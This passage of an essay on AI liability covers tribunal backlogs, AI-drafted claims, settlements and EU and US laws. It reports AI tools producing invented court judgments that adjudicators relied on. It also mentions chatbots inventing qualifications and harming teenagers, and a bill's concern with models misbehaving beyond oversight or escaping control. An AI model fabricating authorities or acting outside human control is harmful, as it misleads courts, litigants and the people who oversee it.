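Wilf-Townsend wants lawmakers to stop relying on private lawsuits to set the basic rules. They could give more of the work to regulatory agencies or independent auditors. They could also set clear rules for liability and create safe harbours, which protect anyone who takes specified precautions. For example, a safe harbour might protect a clinic from damages if it had tested its chatbot on the 50 questions patients ask most often. He also suggests new procedural rules to speed up litigation. Even without those rules,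 judges could put more weight on deciding early and less on gathering further evidence.

The best reply is that legislatures delay too, and for similar reasons. The EU postponed its duties for AI used in hiring and credit before they took effect, and Colorado removed its duty of care. Companies had as much reason to lobby against those duties as to defend themselves in court, and legislators, unlike judges, may openly consider what a rule would cost an industry. Wilf-Townsend knows that Congress is not very responsive and that US agencies are under strain, but his remedies depend on these institutions, or their state counterparts, doing better than they have so far.

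For most deployers, his argument about investment matters less than his argument about clarity. Air Canada could correct its chatbot cheaply however long the tribunal took, and the dispute over two German doctors' titles had little economic importance. Mobley is the exception because so many employers use Workday's software. If a court found in 2028 that its screening features discriminate, far more employers would have to change their recruitment than if it had done so in 2023.

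Asking judges to hurry can also lead them to rule on thin evidence. Schauer would trust such early rulings least, and the Hamburg order about Grok is an example. A reasonable compromise is for courts to decide pure questions of law early, such as whether a software company can be an employer's agent, and take more time over whether a particular program discriminates.

### More claims than tribunals can hear

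The first table may also understate the wait for someone who brings a claim today. Claims to employment tribunals in the United Kingdom rose by 39 per cent in a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. At the end of March 2026, 64,000 single claims were unresolved. The same article puts the increase in this backlog at 55 per cent, but *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) puts the backlog a year earlier at 45,000, which would make the increase 42 per cent.

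Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports that open single claims had reached 70,000 by the end of June, with another 467,000 claims brought by workers in groups. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer at Irwin Mitchell, says tribunals may not hear some claims until 2030 or later. A British worker dismissed today because of AI could therefore wait longer for a first ruling than anyone in the table.

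From 1 January 2027, British employees will need six months' service instead of two years to claim unfair dismissal, and the cap on compensation will disappear. This legislation will add to the tribunal queue by allowing more people to claim, so each claimant may wait longer for a ruling.

The workload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which decided the LVL80 case, has grown by more than 70 per cent in three years, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. Courts in Hangzhou handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, up 61.68 per cent from the year before, according to Eraslan's *China's courts draw a line in the sand*, an essay on the advocacy site Friends of Socialist China that cites the court's white paper.

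Disputes about AI explain very little of these increases. Zhejiang Daily's reporters searched China's national database of judgments and found 12 cases in which AI had replaced a worker. The database is incomplete, and some employers will have given a different reason for a dismissal, but even several hundred such cases would be a small share of one city's labour disputes in one year. AI is more likely to have lengthened the queue by helping people write claims about other matters.

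### How much AI-written claims explain

The most direct figure comes from Australia, where the Commission's executive director told a Senate committee that 40 to 50 per cent of applicants say they used AI to prepare their case. If the Commission had 100 applications three years ago and has 170 now, between 68 and 85 of today's applicants would have used AI, which is about as many as the 70 extra applications. This does not prove that AI caused the growth, because many of those applicants would have applied without it.

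The Commission's research suggests that AI brings in some new applicants by making it easier to apply, helping people who are unsure of their prospects, and giving others the confidence to bring claims they are not eligible to make. The research does not estimate the size of each group.

In Britain, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline about the 39 per cent rise. The presidents of the employment tribunals, Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, wrote in meeting minutes that AI was "likely behind" more complex claims, more requests for reconsideration, more applications for interim relief and inflated estimates of loss, but they did not attribute the total number of claims to AI. Parsons says delays began long before generative AI, because the system had lacked resources for years. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, a third of the employers that had seen more bullying,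 harassment or discrimination disputes named AI-written complaints as a cause. However, even employers who recognise an AI-written complaint cannot know whether the employee would have complained without AI.

Interim relief is the most convincing example. This emergency order can keep a dismissed employee on full pay until the tribunal decides the claim, but the employee must apply within seven days of the dismissal. Few people without a lawyer would have learned this in time, and a chatbot can now tell them in a minute. Tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year. The presidents' guidance of June 2026 gives a figure of roughly 20 a month across Great Britain, a twelvefold rise. Their minutes suggest that most individual offices each receive roughly 20 a month, which would make the rise more than a hundredfold.

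It matters whether twenty applications a month is the national total or the number at each office, because tribunals postpone other people's hearings to deal with these applications, most of which fail. The new guidance limits each hearing to three hours, including one hour for the judge to read the documents and one to give a decision. At that length, twenty hearings would take 60 hours a month, which is manageable for a whole country but would occupy one judge for about half of every month if each office had that many.

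AI can also improve the system. In August 2026 a casual academic at Macquarie University in Sydney persuaded the Commission that he should be a part-time employee. He had no lawyer and used AI to help with his submissions. Dynamic Business describes the legal test as fairly conventional and suggests the tools mainly helped him see that he had a case.

Chatbots that help people file claims could reduce Shavell's problem of victims who do not sue. In the invented example of the misled airline customers, 20 claims of 300 dollars were too few to justify a 50,000-dollar repair. If chatbots helped 200 customers to claim, the airline would owe 60,000 dollars, more than the repair would cost. But the tribunal would have ten times as many claims to decide, and unless it dealt with them together, the ruling that led the airline to make the repair might come later.

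### Disclosure rules and invented judgments

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose this and check that the document is accurate and relevant. Witnesses must also confirm that their evidence is in their own words and based on their own knowledge. The British guidance permits AI but makes people responsible for keeping their submissions short, relevant and accurate.

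Disclosing AI use will not by itself remove weak claims. Sadnan Khan had worked at the supermarket chain Aldi for three days less than the six months he needed to claim unfair dismissal. His AI-drafted submissions counted from the wrong date. The Commission pointed out the problem within two days of his application and later warned him twice in plain English that he would probably lose. He continued, and in August 2026 the Commission ordered him to pay 1,230 dollars towards Aldi's costs. Everyone involved already understood what was wrong with the claim, so disclosing that AI had written it would have changed nothing. The disclosure rule may be more useful for research, since the Commission will be able to compare the results of claims written with and without AI.

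Checking AI-drafted documents takes a judge's time even when the claim is sound. Legal Futures' *“AI has its limits”, tribunal tells ex-Axiom Ince employee* reports that Ben Chiu, dismissed by a collapsed English law firm, used AI to help draft an estimate of his losses. The judge accepted the parts that his oral evidence supported, such as his earnings in a new job, but not the whole document. He was awarded £16,262.

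These rules cover the parties, but adjudicators also use AI. In August 2026 Menzi Fakude, a commissioner at the CCMA, South Africa's public body for labour disputes, allowed six former Post Office employees to take their dismissals to arbitration. The Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that protects a failing company from legal claims while it tries to recover. Fakude relied on a Constitutional Court judgment that, he wrote, had found that business rescue did not stop such cases. Broughton (2026), in *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination*, reports that no such judgment exists. The citation belongs to a case about immigration and spousal visas.

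Acting Judge Sean Snyman of the Labour Court concluded that Fakude must have used AI and never checked the result. He called the ruling a "nullity" and stopped the arbitration on 15 October, the day it was due to begin. Fakude had decided only that the claims could proceed, so Snyman did not set aside an award, as some reports say. The full review of Fakude's ruling is still to come. Snyman also found that the law barred the employees' claims until the rescue procedure ended. That procedure had begun in 2023, and the employees had been dismissed in December 2025, ten months before Snyman's decision.

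In July another Labour Court judge suspended disciplinary hearings against three municipal employees because the chairperson appeared to have relied on invented authorities (Moyo, 2026, *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*). Bizcommunity's *Acting judge told to explain possible AI ‘hallucinations’ in judgment* reports that an appeal hearing then found at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations in an acting judge's judgment.

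Such errors are especially dangerous in a system that builds norms from past decisions. If nobody had challenged Fakude's ruling, a later commissioner could have cited it, and the invented judgment would then have had a real ruling behind it. The Post Office's lawyers looked up the citation, but an employee without a lawyer may not know how to do that. Snyman says an arbitrator who uses AI for research must confirm that a judgment exists and then read it. According to the law firm ENSafrica, India's Supreme Court has gone further and held that a judgment supported by invented material must be set aside. That protects the law from false precedents, but a party with a good case will have to start again if the judge was careless.

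## Harms that never reach a ruling, and laws meant to repair this

AI on Trial is a collection of 500 AI-related cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions. The largest group concerns lawyers' and judges' use of AI, such as disputes involving invented judgments. In *Beyond Regulation*, Assunção (2025) counts 92 cases in this group, 56 on intellectual property and 49 on public authorities' use of AI. Together they make up 39 per cent of the collection. Cases about lawyers' and judges' use of AI grew from 3 in 2021 to 32 in 2024, while intellectual property cases rose from fewer than five a year before 2022 to 27 in 2024.

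In each of these groups, someone is well placed to notice the problem. The opposing lawyer looks up the invented citation, the picture agency recognises its own photographs, and the visa applicant receives a refusal. In Haghshenas v. Canada (2023), the applicant challenged a refusal because immigration officers had used a processing tool called Chinook. The court upheld the refusal because an officer had made the final decision. A worker whose app stops offering shifts has much less evidence of a problem.

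The United States also dominates the trackers. In the *AI Disputes Monitor*, published by the consultancy J.S. Held, 93 per cent of AI cases are in the United States, with many pending in California, New York and Illinois. But the monitor relies on publicly accessible sources, and American court filings are unusually easy to search. A Chinese arbitration or a British settlement may leave no public trace, so the figure partly reflects which disputes outsiders can see.

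### Settled before anyone ruled

Pa Edrissa Manjang delivered food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, England, and repeatedly had trouble with the face checks required to use the app. In 2021 the company removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" between his photographs. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that he went to an employment tribunal that October, claiming indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. His union said the number of selfies the company demanded amounted to racial harassment (BBC News, *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*).

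Uber asked the tribunal to throw out the claims or make Manjang pay a deposit to continue. The tribunal refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. It had set aside 17 days in November 2024 for the final hearing, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, a statement from the EHRC, Britain's equality body, which helped to fund the case. Uber settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum.

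The law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) pointed out that no tribunal will therefore test in this case whether the software was racially biased. Moss's report calls the technology "ethnically-biased", while Uber said its checks include "robust human review", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*. After two and a half years of litigation, other delivery companies still did not know whether a failed face check justified cutting off someone's income, or what the human reviewer had to do first. Manjang had his account back and was working for Uber Eats again, but the company had never fully explained how he regained access.

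A Japanese dispute took even longer. In August 2019 IBM Japan announced that it would use its Watson AI system in pay reviews. The union JMITU asked which factors the system used and what it suggested to managers, but the company refused to say. In April 2020 the union complained to Tokyo's labour relations commission, a public body for disputes between unions and employers, that the company had failed to bargain in good faith (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Japan*, 2022). The two sides settled on 1 August 2024.

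The union JMITU's statement *AI不当労働行為事件勝利和解* (2024) sets out the terms of its settlement with IBM Japan. The company must disclose the headings of all the factors the AI system considers and explain how they relate to the criteria in its pay rules. If the union gives specific reasons to question a member's assessment, such as a pay rise of zero, the company must also disclose what the AI proposed, as far as needed to resolve the question. It must discuss in good faith any later doubts about the method.

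HRD's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation* reports 40 such factors. The headline is misleading because the commission approved an agreement and did not rule that the law required disclosure. Another Japanese employer could still refuse the same request and argue that its duty to bargain does not cover an algorithm's criteria.

The American law professor Owen Fiss made the classic objection to settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984). He compares it to plea bargaining. The poorer side may agree because it needs money at once, cannot pay for a trial or lacks the information to predict the result, so its consent is partly forced. Fiss also thinks judges have a public task, to work out what the values in statutes and constitutions require. A settlement may bring the parties peace, but it leaves that task undone for everyone else.

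Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that people often find justice in their relationships with each other rather than getting it from the state. The Japanese settlement partly supports this reply. A ruling might only have ordered IBM Japan to resume bargaining, while the agreement specifies what the company must disclose, and other unions can copy the published terms. Fiss's objection is much stronger against the Manjang settlement, because its terms are secret and it left the main factual question unanswered.

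In Germany, companies facing mass claims, such as those over diesel emissions, had settled appeals shortly before the Federal Court of Justice could rule on them. To address this, a law in force since 31 October 2024 lets the court designate a pending appeal as a leading-decision case if it raises a legal question that matters to many other disputes. Lower courts can pause similar cases while they wait for its decision. The parties can still settle or withdraw the appeal, but the court then publishes its answer to the legal question anyway. The answer does not change the result for the parties or formally bind other courts, but a lower court that ignored it would expect to be reversed.

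The judges first used the procedure on the day it became available, in a case about data that outsiders had harvested from Facebook profiles. The parties did not settle, so the court gave an ordinary judgment less than three weeks later. The procedure might be useful if the beauty clinic's dispute over its chatbot reached the court and the clinic then tried to withdraw. But the court would have to find that many other cases depended on the answer, which is doubtful while chatbot suits are rare. The procedure also could not have produced a ruling on Manjang's question, because he settled before the first full hearing, and a company that wants to avoid a leading decision can likewise settle early.

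### Litigants who can choose their cases

Fiss was mainly concerned with unequal bargaining within a single case. Ten years earlier, Marc Galanter had explained how inequality shapes the law itself. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes "one-shotters", who go to court once, from "repeat players", who face many similar cases. One-shotters care about the result of their case, but repeat players can also care about the rule it sets, so they will settle cases likely to produce a rule that hurts them and fight those likely to produce one that helps them. Over time, the published rulings will favour repeat players even if every judge is fair.

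For example, a rejected applicant might have an even chance of winning 10,000 dollars from an employer, so an offer of 8,000 is better than the gamble. The employer could sensibly offer far more, because a published defeat might lead 99 other applicants to bring the same claim, at a cost of 990,000 dollars. The two sides can settle without doing anything improper, and the claim then never reaches a ruling.

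AI companies are repeat players. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) summarises a count in which OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of 168 AI cases in US federal trial courts. That alone does not prove an imbalance, since the newspapers and publishers that sue OpenAI also have experienced lawyers. The Bartz settlement is closer to what Galanter describes, because it let Anthropic keep a favourable ruling on training.

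Galanter thought that one-shotters could gain the same advantages by organising. The German consumer association's lawsuit against the clinic supports his view. Because the association wanted an injunction and not damages, the clinic could not persuade it to settle by offering more money.

Unions behave less predictably. Politico's journalists pursued their grievance to an award, but JMITU settled because its members needed to know how the software judged them. Britain's equality body had committed in its 2023–24 business plan to legal action over unfair uses of AI at work, and it had the money and expertise of a repeat player. But the claim it was funding belonged to Manjang, who after two and a half years could reasonably prefer a payout to setting a precedent.

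An organisation is therefore most likely to get a ruling when it can sue in its own name and does not depend on the money at stake. French works councils could sue in this way over their right to be consulted. Legislators who want more rulings on AI could let consumer associations, unions and equality bodies bring such claims. This would probably lead to more rulings than paying for individuals' lawyers.

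Galanter's theory explains Air Canada's conduct less well. A company thinking about future cases would have paid Moffatt's small claim before the tribunal could publish a decision. The airline probably did not see the claim as a test case.

### Evidence inside the system

An organised claimant may still have no access to the logs, test results or training records that would prove its case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses this problem for people injured by products. Member states must apply it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which the Hangzhou judges did not do in their chatbot ruling.

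Product liability under the directive does not depend on carelessness, but the injured person must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Suppose an app that recommends insulin doses gives a patient a dangerously high figure. She first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible, perhaps a screenshot and her medical records. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read the documents, but their presence does not automatically block disclosure.

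If the manufacturer withholds what the court ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If she establishes a defect and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm.

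A further presumption applies to systems that remain obscure even after disclosure. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the app recommended the right dose and the patient entered another. Claimants benefit because the company that has the evidence now loses if nobody produces it.

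The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own, so it would not have helped Moffatt, the Finnish borrower or an applicant whom Workday's software screened out. It mainly makes manufacturers liable, so it usually does not cover a deployer that only uses a system. A deployer that substantially modifies a system may count as its manufacturer.

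Chatbots may cause a dispute over what this law covers. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, including the content of e-books and media files. A company could argue that a chatbot's harmful advice is information, while a bereaved parent would answer that a defective design caused the software to generate it. The Florida judge in Garcia made a similar distinction before the case settled.

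A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of the disputes that involve deployers. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault under national law. It would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. For example, a hospital that ignored the instructions for a diagnostic program would have had to show that this mistake did not lead to the harmful output.

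The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement between governments and the European Parliament. Some governments and businesses had doubted that Europe needed another liability law in addition to the revised product rules and the AI Act. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

As a result, someone who loses money because a deployer was careless has to rely on national rules of evidence, which differ widely. Claimants in discrimination cases are better off because they can still rely on the shift in the burden of proof that helped Pocornie. The withdrawn directive would therefore have mattered most for ordinary carelessness with high-risk systems. It would not have applied in the same way to an airline chatbot, which would not normally count as high-risk.

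### Decisions workers did not know about

Rules on evidence help only people who already suspect that a system harmed them. Manjang knew about the face checks, but according to the EHRC, Uber Eats had not told him that his account was being deactivated or given him an effective way to challenge it. Falkner, the EHRC's chairwoman, said he should never have had to bring a legal claim just to understand the process.

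The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who work through apps. A platform must tell workers, no later than their first working day, that it uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them, what kinds of decisions these systems make, and the main parameters they use. It must also give this information to workers' representatives. Most of these rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

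If Manjang's case had arisen in the EU under the directive, a person would have had to make the decision to suspend his account. Uber Eats would have had to give him written reasons by the day the suspension took effect and, if he asked for a review, a substantiated answer within two weeks. If the suspension had infringed his rights, the company would have had to correct it or compensate him.

The Amsterdam judges found Uber's human reviews largely symbolic, which shows why the last safeguard needs reviewers who do more than sign off on decisions. The directive requires platforms to use enough people for oversight, give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from punishment for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Under these duties, a platform would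 find it hard to defend a reviewer who approves 200 suspensions an hour. But the directive establishes the right to a review without settling every question about its quality, so a court may still have to decide how many approvals an hour are too many.

Its protection covers only digital labour platforms. An office worker whose employer buys a performance-scoring program must rely on data protection law, any works council and the AI Act. The Act will require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but only from December 2027.

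A duty to inform can also fail, as it has in New York City. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish a yearly bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, and the law gives employers much discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. The platform directive avoids part of this uncertainty because it covers decision-making systems broadly and requires platforms to inform workers directly.

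### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, removes one argument that companies might use once a claimant has found them. When someone claims that an AI system harmed them, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the defendant may still present evidence on "causation or foreseeability" and on how much other people were at fault.

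The Canadian tribunal and the German court each rejected a similar defence without such a statute. In California the statute now bars that defence, which saves claimants the time and legal fees of arguing against it. It also covers the whole chain from developer to deployer, so neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

But it does not make the company liable. A clinic in California could still argue that nobody could have foreseen its chatbot inventing a medical qualification, or that the supplier was mainly to blame. The first argument relies on much the same facts as the forbidden one, so judges will have to distinguish the two. A good test would be whether the company can describe what it checked before launch. If it can only say that large language models are unpredictable, it is blaming the machine rather than defending its own care.

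DLA Piper thinks the Canadian and German rulings may show that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for the chatbots on their own websites. That describes the German ruling, from Hamm, better than the Canadian one, Moffatt, which depended on negligence. California's AB 316 keeps the distinction between strict liability and negligence, so a claimant who relies on negligence must still prove it.

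### Harm too small, too spread out or too large

Even when claimants have evidence and notice, a damages claim covers one person's loss, and some of AI's harms show up only across a group. Suppose a screening program cuts older applicants' chance of getting a job from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. If 1,000 of them apply for jobs worth 50,000 dollars each, the group loses ten jobs, worth 500,000 dollars in total. But no single applicant can prove that they would probably have been hired, because each had only a 2 per cent chance even with a fair program.

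If a court compensates only losses that the program probably caused, the employer owes nothing. Some courts compensate a lost chance, but here that would be worth 500 dollars per applicant, too little to pay for an expert on hiring software. A collective action could combine the claims if the applicants knew about the program and the court let them proceed together, which Workday is now contesting. An advance rule can deal with the harm more directly by making the employer compare success rates every year and correct the program before anyone proves a personal loss.

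Very large harms cause a different problem, because a company can lose only what it owns. If a developer has assets of $5 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is $5 million. Liability would therefore make it bear only about a twentieth of the risk. Shavell identified this weakness of liability when injurers cannot pay. Insurance would raise the developer's share only if insurers sold enough coverage. Courts also usually learn from a series of cases, which here would require several catastrophes.

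The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, shows what an advance rule could add. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the bill covers risks such as a model materially contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. Large developers would have to publish a plan for these risks and undergo an annual independent audit. Tribunals never hear about near misses, because no one has a loss to claim, but the bill would also require developers to report incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

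The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use before any harm occurred. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. Breaking an order could cost up to 10 million dollars per violation per day. Courts can issue urgent injunctions too, as the San Francisco judge did over one man's ChatGPT account, but only after somebody learns of the danger and brings a case. Officials who received audits and incident reports would have a reason to look for such dangers.

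The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under Kaplow's distinction, this is a loose standard, since people could disagree enormously about both the benefits and the risk. The bill mostly sets the procedure in advance and leaves auditors and officials to decide how much safety is enough. It also regulates developers of the largest models, so it would impose no new duties on an employer or airline that deploys one.

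### Whether federal law would displace injury claims

The same bill would stop states from passing certain AI laws, which raises the question of whether Congress might also stop people harmed by AI from suing. Most American claims over injury, negligence and defective products are tort claims under state law, which judges largely developed case by case. Federal law can override state law, including tort law, through pre-emption.

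A moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, it would also have blocked lawsuits over deaths caused by autonomous vehicles and misdiagnosis by medical AI, however avoidable the harm, because the Supreme Court treats damages claims as a form of regulation. This was an opponent's reading of the text, but the risk was worth taking seriously. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

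In March 2026 the White House proposed a narrower framework. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, states would keep their generally applicable laws but could not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) describes this as shielding developers from lawsuits. The framework could remove claims like that of the woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her. It would have much less effect on an applicant suing an employer for the employer's own discrimination.

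House members then circulated a draft that expressly protected people's right to sue. It would preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims", and end the pre-emption after three years, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), which Congresswoman Trahan's office published in June. The FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to committee on 23 July according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is less explicit about this right.

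*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and regulate deployers through consumer protection, civil rights and similar laws. The bill does not name tort or common law, but negligence law applies to everyone, so claims like those of Moffatt, Mobley and Garcia should survive.

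The bill less clearly permits a claim that a developer negligently failed to warn the public about dangerous test results. Such a claim would concern disclosure of catastrophic risks, a subject the bill reserves to federal law. The bill bars any state "requirement" on such subjects, and the Supreme Court has read that word in other statutes to include duties that courts enforce through damages. The claimant would rely on the bill's exception for general laws and would probably have the better argument, but adding a sentence to the bill to preserve tort claims would avoid the dispute.

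ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, has a broader worry that courts could apply the bill's pre-emption to state laws protecting patients and consumers. It also objects that the pre-emption has no end date, and that the bill would displace state rules at once, while the private auditing market meant to replace them would take years to develop. This last objection is strong, because neither system would fully apply during those years.

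Senators were negotiating their own bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and override state AI laws. Whether a jury's verdict would count as a state AI law would depend on the bill's wording, which the senators had not published.

Other proposals would leave more room for lawsuits or create new grounds for them. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill with a general clause preserving the common law, though some of its provisions would override conflicting state rules. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a federal product liability claim against developers and deployers. Its findings refer to teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them. Law360's *House, Senate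 Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October to make suing developers easier. None of these proposals was known to have become law by early December 2026.

A car safety bill shows how explicitly Congress can bar tort claims. U.S. Congress' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), which House members introduced in August, would prohibit common-law liability for failing to equip a vehicle beyond federal safety standards. The bill is not specific to AI, but if it passed and a federal standard ever covered automated driving software, a manufacturer that met the standard could cite the law to oppose an injured person's claim that a careful company would have done more.
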